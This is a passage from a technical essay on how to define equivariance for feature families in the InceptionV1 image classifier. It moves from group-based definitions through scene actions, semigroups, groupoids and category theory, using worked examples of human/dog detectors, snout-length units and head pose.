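Suppose a person on the left gives H an activation of 3, a dog on the right gives D an activation of 2, and the other two activations are zero. The table shows what happens when we mirror the arrangement, swap the human and dog activations at each position, or do both.

| Change | Inputs above zero | A | B |
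|---|---|---|---|
| None | H_left = 3, D_right = 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Mirroring | D_left = 2, H_right = 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Category swap | D_left = 3, H_right = 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | H_left = 2, D_right = 3 | 5 | 0 |

Mirroring exchanges A and B. Swapping human and dog inputs also exchanges them, and doing both leaves each unit fixed. The formulas give the same result for any other activations. (The example assumes that H and D respond equally to a person or dog and to its mirror image. Otherwise mirroring would also have to exchange left- and right-facing versions of the inputs.)

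Together with the identity, these changes form a group of order four. Its members rearrange the four inputs in four different ways but the two outputs in only two. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar case, a layer they designed to be equivariant to mirroring. They found that reusing the same weights for two mirrored pairs of inputs enlarged the symmetry to a group of order four, because the pairs could then swap places. In the example here, the human detector's two activations are one pair and the dog detector's two are the other.

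An analyst looking only at A and B cannot tell which change swapped them. The difference is in the inputs. Mirroring the photograph would produce the second row, while the third row comes from editing activations inside the network. One could also photograph a dog on the left and a person on the right, but their activations might not be exactly 3 and 2.

The category swap also breaks more easily than the mirror flip. Suppose the dog detector's weights are +½ and −½, while the human detector's stay at +1 and −1. Mirroring still exchanges A and B exactly, with an activation of 4 for A on the original scene and for B on the mirrored one. After the category swap, however, B's activation is 3.5. One could repair this by allowing fixed positive factors in the exchange, doubling each human activation when it becomes a dog activation and halving each dog activation when it becomes a human one. But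 if the dog weights also differed in size between the two sides, so that A had −½ on the left and +1 on the right, no such factor would work, whereas the flip would still hold exactly as long as B had the mirrored weights.

InceptionV1 probably has such irregularities. Olah and colleagues mention several human detectors and a group of other inputs that are only "mainly" dog detectors, and they do not say that the two groups are the same size. A category swap needs a one-to-one match between the groups, so their description supports the flip better than the swap.

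### A parallel in colour

Colour-contrast units show the same overlap between two transformations. Each responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Consider a unit that prefers red on the left and cyan on the right. Shifting every hue by 180° around the colour wheel gives cyan on the left and red on the right, and so does rotating the original arrangement by 180°. Olah and colleagues write this rule as

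(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

Doing both therefore returns the original unit, as mirroring and swapping do in the worked example. If hue and orientation each came in eight steps of 45°, the 64 combinations would describe only 32 different units, because each unit would have two descriptions. This is why the diagram in the 2020 article covers all 360° of orientation but only 180° of hue.

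The units exchange places in the same way in both examples, but the hue shift also acts on images. Software can shift the hue of every pixel by 180°, whatever the picture shows, and a second 180° shift restores the original hues. The category swap has no comparable operation on images. The comparison therefore supports the claim that human and dog units can take part in the same kind of symmetry as colour-contrast units, but it doesn't remove the strict view's reason for treating them differently.

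### Where the symmetry begins and ends

The proof covers one layer at a time. Two successive symmetric layers combine into a symmetric whole only if the exchange on the first layer's outputs is the same as the exchange on the second layer's inputs. For horizontal flips, the symmetry could hold through the whole network, from the pixels to the final categories, because mirroring a photograph of a spaniel doesn't change the correct category.

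A category swap can hold only over a range of layers. Dog-head units in InceptionV1 draw on eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A human detector may also use eyes, but much of its other input presumably comes from hair, skin or clothing. For the rule to hold at that layer, each dog part would need a human partner that connects to the human detector with the same weights as the dog part has to the dog-head unit. A nose might be a reasonable partner for a snout, but hair matches fur less well because it covers only part of a person's head, while fur covers a dog's whole head. In earlier layers, the inputs are edges and colours, which have no dog or human versions to swap.

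At the output end, the dog units help the network choose among about a hundred kinds of dog. ImageNet has no matching set of kinds of people, so no permutation of the final categories could correspond to swapping human and dog units. Some branches might stay symmetric through more layers. For example, a unit for any mammal's head could receive equal weights from human and dog units, just as the pose-invariant dog unit combines left and right. The branches that tell breeds apart would still break the symmetry.

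Without a connection to the pixels, T is also harder to define. For a flip, geometry determines which pixels are exchanged, and one can then look for partners layer by layer, since a unit's partner must have the mirrored weights. For a category swap, the analyst has to choose the first pairs. A layer has hundreds of units, so a search for the pairing that makes the weights agree best will find some agreement by chance. Agreement is more informative if the analyst pairs the units on other grounds, such as what they respond to, and then compares weights that weren't used to choose the pairs.

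Olah and colleagues do not report such a comparison for the human and dog versions, for snout length or for camera perspective. None of the circuits whose weights they discuss connects matched pairs of these kinds. The view from the weights is most needed in these cases, and its condition could hold there, but the 2020 article gives no evidence that it does.

The condition would also apply differently to each case. On the strict view, snout length is a problem because a snout cannot lengthen forever. Exchanging short- and long-snouted units avoids this, since it only swaps two units. But a long snout reaches further from the eyes than a short one, so the weights that locate the snout may need to be at different positions, and relabelling the units cannot move them. Changes of camera perspective could also alter the layout of the weights.

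A family with a missing member could still follow the rule for every connection whose counterpart exists. But the proof would no longer apply, because the transformation would no longer permute the units. An analyst could use the pattern to understand the existing units, but could not infer from it that the whole family is equivariant.

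## Letting the transformation act on scenes or words

A photograph of a person doesn't determine which dog should replace the person, but the photograph records only part of the scene in front of the camera. One can therefore keep the full definition of equivariance, including the group, and let the group act on whatever produces the network's input, which for a photograph is the scene. For a network that processes language, the transformation can act on the words of a sentence, where exchanging "person" and "dog" is easy. Unlike the view from the weights, this view still requires a transformation that starts outside the network.

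### From scenes to activations

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, worked out a formal version of this idea. They wanted to define a disentangled representation, meaning one whose separate parts correspond to separate properties of the world, such as an object's position and its colour. Their definition starts from a set of world states. A process b turns each world state w into an observation, such as an image, and a network h turns the observation into activations. The composite map f(w) = h(b(w)) leads from scenes to activations, and it must satisfy

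f(g·w) = g·f(w)

for every member g of the group and every world state w. The group acts on scenes and on activations, but it doesn't have to act on the images in between.

Their example is a grid with one object, which can move horizontally or vertically and change colour in steps around the colour wheel. An object that leaves the grid on one side comes back on the opposite side, so every move has an inverse. The group combines horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to these three subgroups if it splits into three parts and each subgroup changes only its own part. For instance, the horizontal part can represent eight positions as points on a circle, so that a step to the right turns the point by 45° and eight steps bring it back to the start.

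Higgins and colleagues also trained an existing type of image encoder on pictures of such a grid. Moving or recolouring the object shifted one coordinate of its representation by a roughly constant amount and left the others unchanged. But the coordinates ran along straight lines instead of circles, so the representation did not capture the wrap-around at the edges. The network was approximately equivariant except where the object crossed from one side to the other.

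If two scenes give the same activations, they must still do so after the same transformation is applied to both. Cohen and Welling make this point for images, but it also holds for scenes and decides most of the disputed cases. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when one object hides another. They suggest that an agent could solve this by moving and looking again, and *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes interaction a requirement in its title. InceptionV1 can't move and look again because it receives a single photograph.

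### Turning a head and reflecting a dog

Rotations in space act on scenes without difficulty, since a scene includes the side of the head that the camera misses. But a layer that registers the patch on the hidden cheek is still not equivariant, because the two dogs that differ only in that patch give identical activations before they turn round and different ones after. The left- and right-facing head units may not respond to patches, in which case the two dogs pose no problem for them. A small feature family can therefore be equivariant even when the layer that contains it is not.

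Two units are still too few to describe every possible turn. Suppose a head pointing 30° to the left of the camera and a head pointing 150° to the left, mostly away from the camera, both give the left-facing unit an activation of 5 and the right-facing unit 0. If both heads then turn 60° to the right, the first points 30° to the right of the camera and should activate the right-facing unit, while the second is in full left profile and should activate the left-facing unit. The two heads produce the same activations before the turn but different ones after it, so no action on the two activations can describe the turn. A family with a unit for each of eight directions could satisfy the equation for turns of 45°, much as the curve detectors do for rotations of the picture.

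Restricting the group to the identity and the half-turn probably would not make the left-facing and right-facing units equivariant. If a head facing 30° to the left of the camera makes a half-turn, it ends up facing 150° to the right, with its back to the camera. The right-facing unit would have to respond to the back of the head as strongly as the left-facing unit responds to the face, which is unlikely for a detector that draws on eyes and snouts.

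A better candidate is to reflect only the dog, in a vertical plane through the camera's line of sight. This leaves the room and the lighting as they are, whereas mirroring a photograph also reverses the background. The reflection takes 30° left to 30° right, and likewise for every other angle, and a second reflection restores the original dog. If the dog is directly in front of the camera, the hidden cheek stays hidden, so the reflection reveals no new part of the dog. The visible background changes only in a strip around the dog's outline. Software can do this exactly with a three-dimensional model of a dog, and the two units should then exchange activations.

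When a family of head poses includes rotations about more than one axis, the order of the rotations matters. Turning a head by 90° about one axis and then by 90° about another gives a different result from the opposite order. Higgins and colleagues conclude that no representation can have separate parts for rotations about the three axes, although it can have one part for all rotations and another for colour. An analyst who finds units for turned, tilted and nodding heads shouldn't expect them to form three independent families.

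Letting the transformation act on scenes also changes some of the other verdicts. Camera movements form a group that acts on scenes, and a feature passes if it does not respond to whatever the movement brings into view. Lengthening a snout still fails, because the range of lengths still has ends. Exchanging long and short snouts becomes possible, because a three-dimensional model can have a setting for snout length, which removes the need to stretch a photograph. The change doesn't help a family with a missing member, because its problem is in the units.

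*Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) describes the framework's original definition, in which the group acts on scenes, but lets the group act directly on the data as a more practical choice. For images, this brings back the strict view's image test, which turned heads fail.

### What replaces the person

We can exchange people and dogs in scenes by describing each scene as a list of objects, each with a kind, position, size, pose and surface, and swapping "human" and "dog" as the kind. This swap is its own inverse, but the other properties must be defined for both species, and the choice of definitions changes the resulting picture.

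Swapping a person for a dog requires a rule for size. If the swap preserves height in metres, a man of 1.8 metres becomes a dog 1.8 metres tall, which is larger than any in the training photographs. If it preserves rank within the species, a tall man becomes a tall dog, perhaps 80 centimetres high. Both rules can be undone, and they lead to different predicted activations. Pose is harder, because although a sitting person can become a sitting dog, a person holding a cup has no obvious counterpart. The swap also requires a rule for position, since the dog could stand where the person's feet were or appear where the face was.

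A better rule cannot remove the difficulty with fur. People have no coat, so to make the swap reversible, the description of each person must include the coat that the dog will have. Two descriptions can then give the same photograph of a person while one includes a poodle's coat and the other a terrier's. The requirement on scenes with equal activations means that the family must respond the same way to the poodle and the terrier after the swap. A unit for dogs in general might do so, but units that help distinguish a hundred dog breeds cannot, so the species swap can at best hold for features that ignore breed.

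A fixed library of objects removes the ambiguity. In *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022), scenes contain objects from a library of N items, and the group consists of all permutations of the library. If a permutation sends item 4 to item 5, every scene with item 4 becomes the scene with item 5 in its place. The paper studies models that predict how a scene will change, and defines an "equivariance error" that is zero if replacing the objects before the prediction gives the same result as replacing them afterwards. With a library of particular people and particular dogs, a species swap would be equally definite, but it would depend on how someone chose to pair the people with the dogs.

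### Exchanging words

A sentence doesn't specify size, pose or fur unless it mentions them, so swapping two words is an exact action on sentences. Swapping "dog" and "person" turns "the dog follows the person" into "the person follows the dog", and swapping them again restores the original. The rule applies to every sentence, including those that contain neither word, and its definition doesn't depend on a network.

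In *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*, Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2020) proposed that compositionality in language is a form of group equivariance. People understand new sentences by combining the meanings and roles of familiar parts, which ordinary networks often fail to do. Gordon and colleagues tested the proposal on SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. If a network is equivariant to exchanging "walk" and "jump" in the command and WALK and JUMP in the output, and it translates "walk twice" correctly, then it must also translate "jump twice" correctly, even if that command never occurred in training.

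Gordon and colleagues built the symmetry into the network's design, as Cohen and Welling did with quarter-turns. This approach suits two of SCAN's tests, one that puts a known verb in new combinations and one that uses "right" in a new way. According to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023), each test needs a group of only two members. That paper adds "up" and "down" to the commands to create tasks that need groups of up to eight members. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) reuses Gordon and colleagues' design and extends its group from four verbs to eight, in a network with about 130,000 parameters. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) reports stronger equivariance from a different design. These results support the claim that a category swap can satisfy the full definition. They give no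 reason to think that an ordinary image classifier learns such a swap, because the designers chose which words to exchange in each case.

An exact swap of input words can also have no corresponding transformation of the outputs. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks* (2024) reports Gordon and colleagues' observation that their method cannot handle replacing "and" with "after". "Jump and walk" means JUMP WALK, while "jump after walk" means WALK JUMP, and no fixed relabelling of actions turns the first kind of output into the second for all commands.

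Under SCAN's rules, no action on the outputs, however complicated, can match the exchange of "and" with "after". "Turn left and jump" and "jump left" both translate as a left turn followed by a jump. The exchange changes the first command to "turn left after jump", which puts the jump first, but leaves the second command unchanged. The two outputs were equal and now differ, as with the two dogs. Input labels can always be permuted, but the task determines whether the correct outputs permit a matching action.

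### Exchanging words and colours together

*Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (Akyürek and Andreas, 2022) extends the idea to questions about pictures. Its definition uses a lexicon, which gives each symbol a type and records which symbols mean the same thing. For example, the word "yellow" is equivalent to the visual code for yellow surfaces and has the same type as "green". A task is compositional with respect to the lexicon if one can tell whether an example is correct from the types and equivalences of its symbols alone.

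It follows that any replacement of symbols that preserves types and equivalences turns correct examples into correct examples. The correctness check has the same input before and after the replacement, so its result is the same. For example, suppose a picture has one green and one yellow object, and the question is "How many green objects?" The answer is 1, and it stays 1 if we swap the two colours in both the question and the picture. If green becomes yellow but yellow stays the same, the picture has two yellow objects and the old answer is wrong.

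The team used these exchanges to create extra training examples. An auxiliary network first converted each picture into a 16×16 grid of codes from a vocabulary of 32. A statistical procedure then matched words to the codes they tended to occur with, and assigned the same type to words that occurred in the same contexts. The main test was CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. In the training scenes, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test scenes, the two sets of colours are swapped.

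| Training method | CLEVR-CoGenT, colours reversed | CLEVR, standard test | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added examples | 73.3% | 93.6% | 0.66 |
| One-way replacement | 84.4% | 90.8% | 0.81 |
| Exchange | 85.9% | 92.0% | 0.81 |

COGS tests translation of English sentences into logical formulas. The exchange improved accuracy on both tests of new combinations but slightly lowered it on the standard CLEVR test. One-way replacement, which has no inverse and can produce wrong examples, did nearly as well on the reversed colours and equally well on COGS. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from recombining familiar parts, and comparatively little from the exchange being a symmetry.

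Colours are an easy case for this procedure because each code describes a small region of the picture, and a yellow region can become green without anything moving. A dog and a person have different outlines, so exchanging codes region by region would put fur on a human shape. Akyürek and Andreas mention a related limit: if one code stands for both a colour and a texture, exchanging codes changes both. Several codes can also match one word. If "yellow" has one code for lit surfaces and another for shaded ones, while "green" has only one code, the exchange sends both yellow codes to the same green code and loses the distinction between them. The result is still a correct example, but the exchange is no longer a permutation.

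### Inventing an action on paper

The main objection to this view is that it excludes too little. An arbitrary list that pairs human scenes with dog scenes gives a group action, just as it does for photographs. Scenes of people and teapots can be paired in the same way, so if any exchange of scenes counts, we learn nothing specific about humans and dogs from the fact that one exists.

The activations don't necessarily constrain the choice of transformation. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that if f maps scenes one-to-one onto activations, the equation can be used to define the action on activations. The same loophole exists for functions on images. Requiring the action to swap the human and dog units closes it, but someone could still measure the activations first and then pair the scenes to fit them.

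Higgins and colleagues face a version of this problem. The group for their grid world may also split into subgroups that mix colour with position, and their definition applies to these too. They assume that the world has a "natural" way of splitting the group, hope that agents will discover it by acting, and leave how to find it to future work. The assumption is harmless for rotations, because geometry defines what a rotation is, but no comparable fact determines which dog corresponds to which person.

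Akyürek and Andreas point out that their own definition has a trivial case too. If every symbol has its own type and no two symbols are equivalent, every task counts as compositional. This is harmless here because the only replacement that preserves all the types changes nothing. A useful exchange requires claiming that two symbols share a type, which can be wrong.

### Predicting the activations in advance

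The same remedy applies to scenes. The claim becomes testable if we fix both the exchange of scenes and a simple map on activations in advance, then use them to predict the activations for scenes we didn't use to choose either one. A network can fail this test regardless of which actions can be defined mathematically.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera et al., 2023) gives a precise example of what a simple map could be. It studies CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into vectors, with similar vectors for images and captions that match. The captions combine factors, as in "a photo of a big cat eating", where the size, animal and activity can each vary. A set of these vectors is called decomposable if each is a sum of one vector per factor. Changing "cat" to "dog" then adds the same vector whatever the rest of the caption is. Suppose the vector for a cat eating is (2,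 1), for a dog eating (5, 1) and for a cat drinking (2, 4). If the set is decomposable, the vector for a dog drinking must be (5, 4).

Trager and colleagues connect this to Higgins and colleagues' definition. The group permutes the options within each factor, for instance exchanging "cat" and "dog" while leaving "eating" alone. The objection is right that this group always acts on the captions. But it has a linear action on the vectors that keeps the factors in separate parts only if the vectors are decomposable, and randomly chosen vectors generally aren't. For two sizes, two animals and two activities, the eight vectors of a decomposable set span at most four dimensions, while eight random vectors in a large space span eight.

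Linearity without separate parts would be too weak a requirement. If the eight vectors are linearly independent, a linear map exists for every permutation of them, including meaningless ones. Similarly, if an analyst fits a matrix to a few hundred pairs of scenes in a layer with more units than pairs, the matrix can reproduce every pair perfectly and still fail to predict the next one.

The evidence that CLIP's caption vectors are decomposable is moderately good. In three-dimensional plots, including one for big and small cats and dogs eating and drinking, corresponding edges are roughly parallel. Trager and colleagues also classified photographs by object and attribute using sums of factor vectors in place of the vectors for full captions. On one dataset, this reduced 28,175 vectors to 360 and raised the share of pairs the model got right from 7.7% to 11.5%. On another, the share fell from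 12.4% to 10.8%. Exact decomposability would have left both shares unchanged, so the sums are only approximations. Some combinations are also hard to decompose, such as "green house", where the second word affects the meaning of the first.

These results mostly concern captions, whose wording already separates the animal from the activity, and directions in CLIP's vectors rather than matched units. A comparable test for the human and dog units in InceptionV1 could use rendered scenes with, say, fifty people and fifty dogs. It would pair each person with the dog of the same size rank and render each of them in the same spot in the same rooms. If a person on a sofa activates the human unit at 6 and the dog unit at 1, the paired dog on that sofa should activate the human unit at 1 and the dog unit at 6.

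The comparison is worth repeating with the dogs paired at random. If both pairings predict the activations equally well, the units respond to little beyond the category. If pairing by size predicts them better, the match also extends to size, with large people corresponding to large dogs. If both fail, one can still search for a pairing that fits, but it would count as evidence only if it predicted the activations for new people and new dogs.

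## Replacing the group with a weaker structure

Lengthening a snout fails the strict view's test because the change has no inverse. One response is to keep the equation f(g·x) = g·f(x) but drop the requirement that the transformations form a group. Olah and colleagues allow for a weaker structure but don't name one. Several exist in mathematics, and each omits a different part of the definition of a group, so they differ in which cases they cover and which conclusions no longer follow.

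### Transformations without inverses

A semigroup of transformations contains every composition of its members, but needs neither inverses nor the identity. A monoid is a semigroup that contains the identity. *Deep Scale-spaces* (Worrall and Welling, 2019) uses semigroups to design networks for objects that appear at different sizes. Shrinking a digital picture discards detail that enlarging it cannot restore. The paper also gives occlusion, in which one object hides another, as an example of a one-way transformation.

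To shrink a picture properly, software first blurs it so that fine detail doesn't turn into false patterns, then keeps only some of the pixels. A simplified version for a row of pixels replaces each pair with its average, so (4, 6, 2, 0) becomes (5, 1). The row (5, 5, 1, 1) also becomes (5, 1), so halving has no inverse. Halving (5, 1) again gives (3), the average of all four original pixels. Halvings therefore compose, and together with the identity they form a monoid.

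Worrall and Welling's layer applies the same filter to a picture and to each of its shrunken versions, and keeps the responses in order of size. Suppose the filter reads the first pixel. The row (4, 6, 2, 0) then gives the responses 4, 5 and 3. If we halve the row before applying the layer, the responses are 5 and 3. Halving the input drops the first response and moves the others forward one place. With this as the action on outputs, the layer satisfies the usual equivariance equation. Like halving, this action has no inverse, since the 5 and the 3 do not determine the 4.

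Such layers can be stacked. *Scale Equivariant U-Net* (2022) notes that if two operations each commute with the transformations, applying one after the other does too. With rotations, turning a picture has the same effect on a filter's response as turning the filter the opposite way, which is why an analyst can recognise a family of curve detectors by its rotated weights. This equivalence depends on the opposite turn, which is an inverse, and a weaker structure need not contain inverses. Worrall and Welling have to transform the picture, because the similar formula with a transformed filter is not equivariant.

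Dropping the requirement for inverses helps little with the disputed cases. Members of a semigroup must still be functions, and turning a head is not a function on photographs. A one-way category swap is possible in computer-rendered scenes, for example by replacing every person with the same terrier in the same pose. Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the replacement and the identity form a monoid. But suppose one person activates the human unit at 6 and another, in the same place, activates it at 4. Both are replaced by the same terrier, which produces only one activation in the dog unit. That activation cannot equal both 6 and 4, so the match holds only if the human unit responds equally to everyone.

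### Transformations that apply only to some elements

Weinstein (1996), in *Groupoids*, uses a tiled bathroom floor to explain why a group can miss an obvious symmetry. If identical rectangular tiles covered an infinite plane, shifting the whole pattern by one tile would leave it unchanged. A real rectangular floor has only four symmetries: the identity, two reflections and a half-turn. Its pattern still visibly repeats, but shifts don't count as symmetries because they would push some tiles through a wall.

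A groupoid, which consists of objects and arrows between them, can describe this repetition. Two arrows compose if one ends where the other begins, every object has an identity arrow, and every arrow has an inverse. Here the objects are the points of the floor. A symmetry of the infinite tiling gives an arrow from one point of the floor to another if it moves the first to the second. For example, a shift of one tile to the right gives an arrow from every point except those in the rightmost column of tiles.

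*Theory for groupoid equivariant neural networks* (Ibort, Jiménez-Vázquez and Pérez-Pardo, 2026) applies the idea to networks that process bounded regions, where most shifts and rotations move part of the region outside its original boundary. The paper acknowledges that other formalisms also describe partial symmetry. One is the partial group action, which keeps the group but lets each member act on only some elements.

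A groupoid suits a family with a missing member. If one of ten evenly spaced curve detectors is missing, the identity is the only rotation that still permutes the units. As a groupoid, however, the family has nine objects, and a turn of 36° gives an arrow from eight of them. The full family has 100 arrows, one from each unit to each unit including itself, and the reduced family keeps the 81 that don't involve the missing unit. The commuting condition now applies whenever a rotation takes one unit to another and both exist, and it requires the second to respond to the rotated picture as the first did to the original.

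Groupoids can also describe connections, which brings them closer to the view from the weights. Golubitsky and Stewart (2006), in *Nonlinear dynamics of networks*, study networks of interacting systems whose states change over time. The older theory describes symmetry as a group of permutations of the nodes that preserve the network, which they consider rather restrictive. In the groupoid version, an arrow matches the inputs of one node with the inputs of another. Suppose node A sends the same kind of connection to B and C, but only B sends one on to D. Exchanging B and C does not preserve the network. Their inputs still match, so an arrow connects them. (Matches like this can also justify merging nodes into a smaller network.)

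A human unit and a dog unit could match in this way if their inputs correspond, even if the dog unit also feeds units for a hundred breeds and the human unit feeds nothing comparable. Field's *Combinatorial Dynamics* develops a largely equivalent theory of such networks without abstract algebra, so inputs can be matched without calling the result a groupoid.

### Equivariance as a natural transformation

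A category consists of objects and arrows that compose, with an identity arrow for each object. The arrows need not have inverses, and a category in which they all do is a groupoid. A monoid is a category with only one object, and a group is a monoid in which every arrow has an inverse. In *Position*, Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024) propose category theory as a common framework for designing neural networks, partly because groups cannot describe algorithms that discard information as they run, as many path-finding algorithms do.

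To state the commuting condition, one needs a functor, which can assign a set to each object and a function to each arrow, in a way that respects composition. Let the functor F describe the inputs and the functor G the outputs. A natural transformation chooses a function α_X from F(X) to G(X) for each object X, such that

α_Y(F(u)(x)) = G(u)(α_X(x))

for every arrow u from X to Y and every x in F(X). If the category is a group, there is only one object and therefore only one α, and the equation becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x). With several objects, the network may use a different function for each, such as a different unit for each length of snout.

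Gavranović and colleagues also define equivariant maps as maps that preserve a certain algebraic structure, and note that the two definitions agree for monoids. Maruyama (2025), in *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning*, adopts the natural-transformation definition and applies it to groups, groupoids and hierarchies, among other structures. Maruyama proves that, under some technical assumptions, networks built from suitable layers can approximate any continuous map that satisfies the definition. Astwood (2026), in *Theoretical Aspects of Lie Groupoid and Lie Algebroid Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks*, shows that layers based on smooth groupoids are a special case of Maruyama's. These results concern networks designed around a chosen category, not ordinary image classifiers.

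### Three units for snout length

Suppose a layer has one unit each for short, medium and long snouts, with activations S(x), M(x) and L(x) for a scene x. The scenes are computer renderings in which a dog's snout has one of three lengths. Write λ for "lengthen", which turns short snouts into medium ones and medium snouts into long ones, does not apply to long ones, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. For every scene x with a short or medium snout, the commuting condition is

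M(λx) = S(x) and L(λx) = M(x).

The following activations, invented for illustration, satisfy it.

| Snout in the scene | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Long | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Lengthening a short snout gives M the activation of 6 that S had and L the activation of 2 that M had. Lengthening a medium snout gives M the 2 that S had and L the 6 that M had. The condition does not specify S's activation after lengthening, because no unit for even shorter snouts precedes S. L's old activation is not passed on, because no unit for even longer snouts follows L.

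Some consequences of composition remain. If x has a short snout, applying the condition twice gives

L(λλx) = M(λx) = S(x),

so the long unit must respond to the long-snouted version of a dog as the short unit responds to the short-snouted version. In renderings, shortening undoes lengthening, so the transformations form a groupoid. In photographs, a longer snout covers part of the background, and shortening it would require knowing what was there. Lengthening is then a one-way change at best, which a category can describe but a groupoid cannot.

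The category has three objects, one for each length, and six arrows: three identities, the two lengthening steps and their composite. The simplest functors assign to each object the scenes with that length and the activation of the matching unit. A natural transformation then requires M(λx) = S(x) only for short snouts and L(λx) = M(x) only for medium ones. This condition applies to the 6s in the table but not the 2s, so it is weaker than the pair of equations above.

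If the medium unit is removed, both one-step equations are lost because they contain M. Only L(λλx) = S(x) remains, and it applies only to scenes with short snouts. The remaining units' responses to medium snouts are no longer constrained, so the condition would still hold if L responded to them at 5 instead of 2. Removing the long unit instead loses less of the pattern, because M(λx) = S(x) still applies to both short and medium snouts. Neither the complete family nor the two incomplete ones meet the strict definition, but the partial version shows how much of the pattern each retains.

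### The inferences that no longer follow

If transformations lack inverses, an analyst who knows how activations change when a snout gets longer cannot deduce how they change when it gets shorter. A groupoid allows this deduction wherever the transformation applies, unlike a monoid or a general category.

The size of a family also becomes less informative. Under a group of ten rotations, a set of units that the rotations carry into one another must have 1, 2, 5 or 10 members, because the number has to divide ten. If an analyst finds nine such units, the set must be incomplete. In a groupoid, a connected set can have any size, so a set of nine could be complete. Weinstein points out that a groupoid on a finite set of points splits into separate connected sets and contains no information about how they relate. Arrows between snout units therefore don't imply anything about ear units, whereas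 a 36° rotation of the picture acts on every feature family at once.

A finite group also lets us repair an imperfect match by averaging. Suppose the left-facing head unit has an activation of 5 for a picture and the right-facing unit has an activation of 7 for its mirror image. Replacing both values with their average, 6, and averaging the same way for every picture makes the pair exactly equivariant. The general formula, which requires inverses, replaces f(x) with the average of g⁻¹·f(g·x) over all g in the group. A finite groupoid allows a similar average within each connected set, so activations of 5, 6 and 7 for the three matching snout units would all become 6. A general category has no such formula, so Maruyama has to assume that a suitable substitute exists, and notes that averaging provides one for compact groups, which include all finite groups.

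Partial symmetries can also fail when layers follow one another. Add a second layer to the snout example, in which each unit sums the activations of its counterpart and that counterpart's immediate neighbours:

S′ = S + M, M′ = S + M + L, L′ = M + L.

The weights follow the same pattern wherever the units exist. For a short snout, S′ is 6 + 2 = 8. After lengthening, M′ is 2 + 6 + 2 = 10, but the condition requires 8. The extra 2 comes from the short unit's response to the medium snout, which the condition doesn't constrain.

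Ibort and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with a row of five positions and a layer that sums each position's neighbours. One layer respects the partial shift, but two in a row do so only if a margin of positions near the ends is excluded. In a network with nonlinear steps such as ReLU, this margin can grow with every layer after the first. They trained a four-layer network in which each layer reached two pixels in every direction, and tested it under a quarter-turn of only part of the grid. The error was 0.11 with a margin of four pixels and fell to rounding error with a margin of six. Symmetries that apply everywhere need no margin at any depth. A family of three snout units has only one member that isn't at an end, so excluding a margin leaves at most one unit.

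### How little the weakest version requires

Weinstein shows that a groupoid with at most one arrow from any object to any other is just an equivalence relation, which sorts the objects into classes. Drawing arrows between the human unit and the dog unit therefore only puts them in the same class, which the analyst had already assumed.

The commuting condition is a meaningful test only if the transformation applies to a wide enough range of pictures. Suppose one photograph of a person activates the human unit at 5 and one photograph of a dog activates the dog unit at 5. A partial transformation could turn the first photograph into the second and apply to no other picture. It would have an inverse, and the dog unit would respond to the result exactly as the human unit did to the original. Any two units that share a single activation value can meet the condition in this way.

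A wide domain isn't enough either. Three general dog detectors that always responded at 6, whatever the snout length, would satisfy every equation in the snout example. A meaningful claim also requires the units to respond most strongly to different snout lengths.

Ibort and colleagues treat the choice of partial transformations as part of the model, along with the groupoid and its actions on inputs and outputs. They warn that the problem is underdetermined if any of these is left out. They choose the partial transformations before building a network. An analyst of a trained network would have to choose them before measuring the activations, as with exchanges of scenes.

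### Whether to keep the name

Using "equivariance" without a group has good precedent. Worrall and Welling use it for semigroups, Ibort and colleagues for groupoids, and Maruyama for categories. The equation has the same form in all of them, and the group version is a special case of the categorical one. However, these researchers also say which structure they mean. Otherwise, a reader who knows the group definition would expect inverses, restrictions on family size, and stacked layers that remain equivariant, and some of these may be absent.

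The curve family with a missing member can be described as "partially equivariant to rotation" to the extent that the activations match, because rotation is defined independently of the network and most of the comparisons between units still hold. A family could likewise be called partially equivariant to changes in snout length, over a stated range of lengths, if measurements supported it.

The case for the human and dog units is weaker. Besides any missing inverse or limited range, they have no rule for which dog should replace which person. A monoid, a groupoid or a category can describe such a rule once someone has chosen it, but can't supply one. Without a rule, calling the pair "groupoid equivariant" would add nothing to calling it a matched pair.

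## Treating equivariance as a matter of degree

Even the complete curve family satisfies the equation for equivariance only approximately, and the snout and missing-member families satisfy parts of it. One can therefore ask how close a family comes instead of whether it qualifies. A definition that suits this approach comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They study representations, functions φ that turn a picture x into a list of numbers, such as a layer's activations. A representation is equivariant with a transformation g if some map M satisfies

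φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x)

for every picture x.

### One transformation at a time

The definition doesn't mention groups. Lenc and Vedaldi call the nature of the transformation g "in principle arbitrary", although their experiments use only geometric transformations, such as flips, rotations and changes of size. The transformation doesn't need an inverse, and the maps for two transformations don't have to compose. Lengthening snouts by one step therefore qualifies, even if it leaves the longest snouts unchanged.

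The definition still requires g to be a function on pictures, but in practice researchers estimate M from pairs of pictures, which they can collect without having a function. Suppose one photograph of a person appears in two pairs, once with a terrier that activates the dog unit at 6 and once with a poodle that activates it at 4. The map receives the same input both times, so its best prediction is 5, which is wrong by 1 in each case. The lack of a function, which rules out the category swap under the strict view, only adds to the error when equivariance is a matter of degree.

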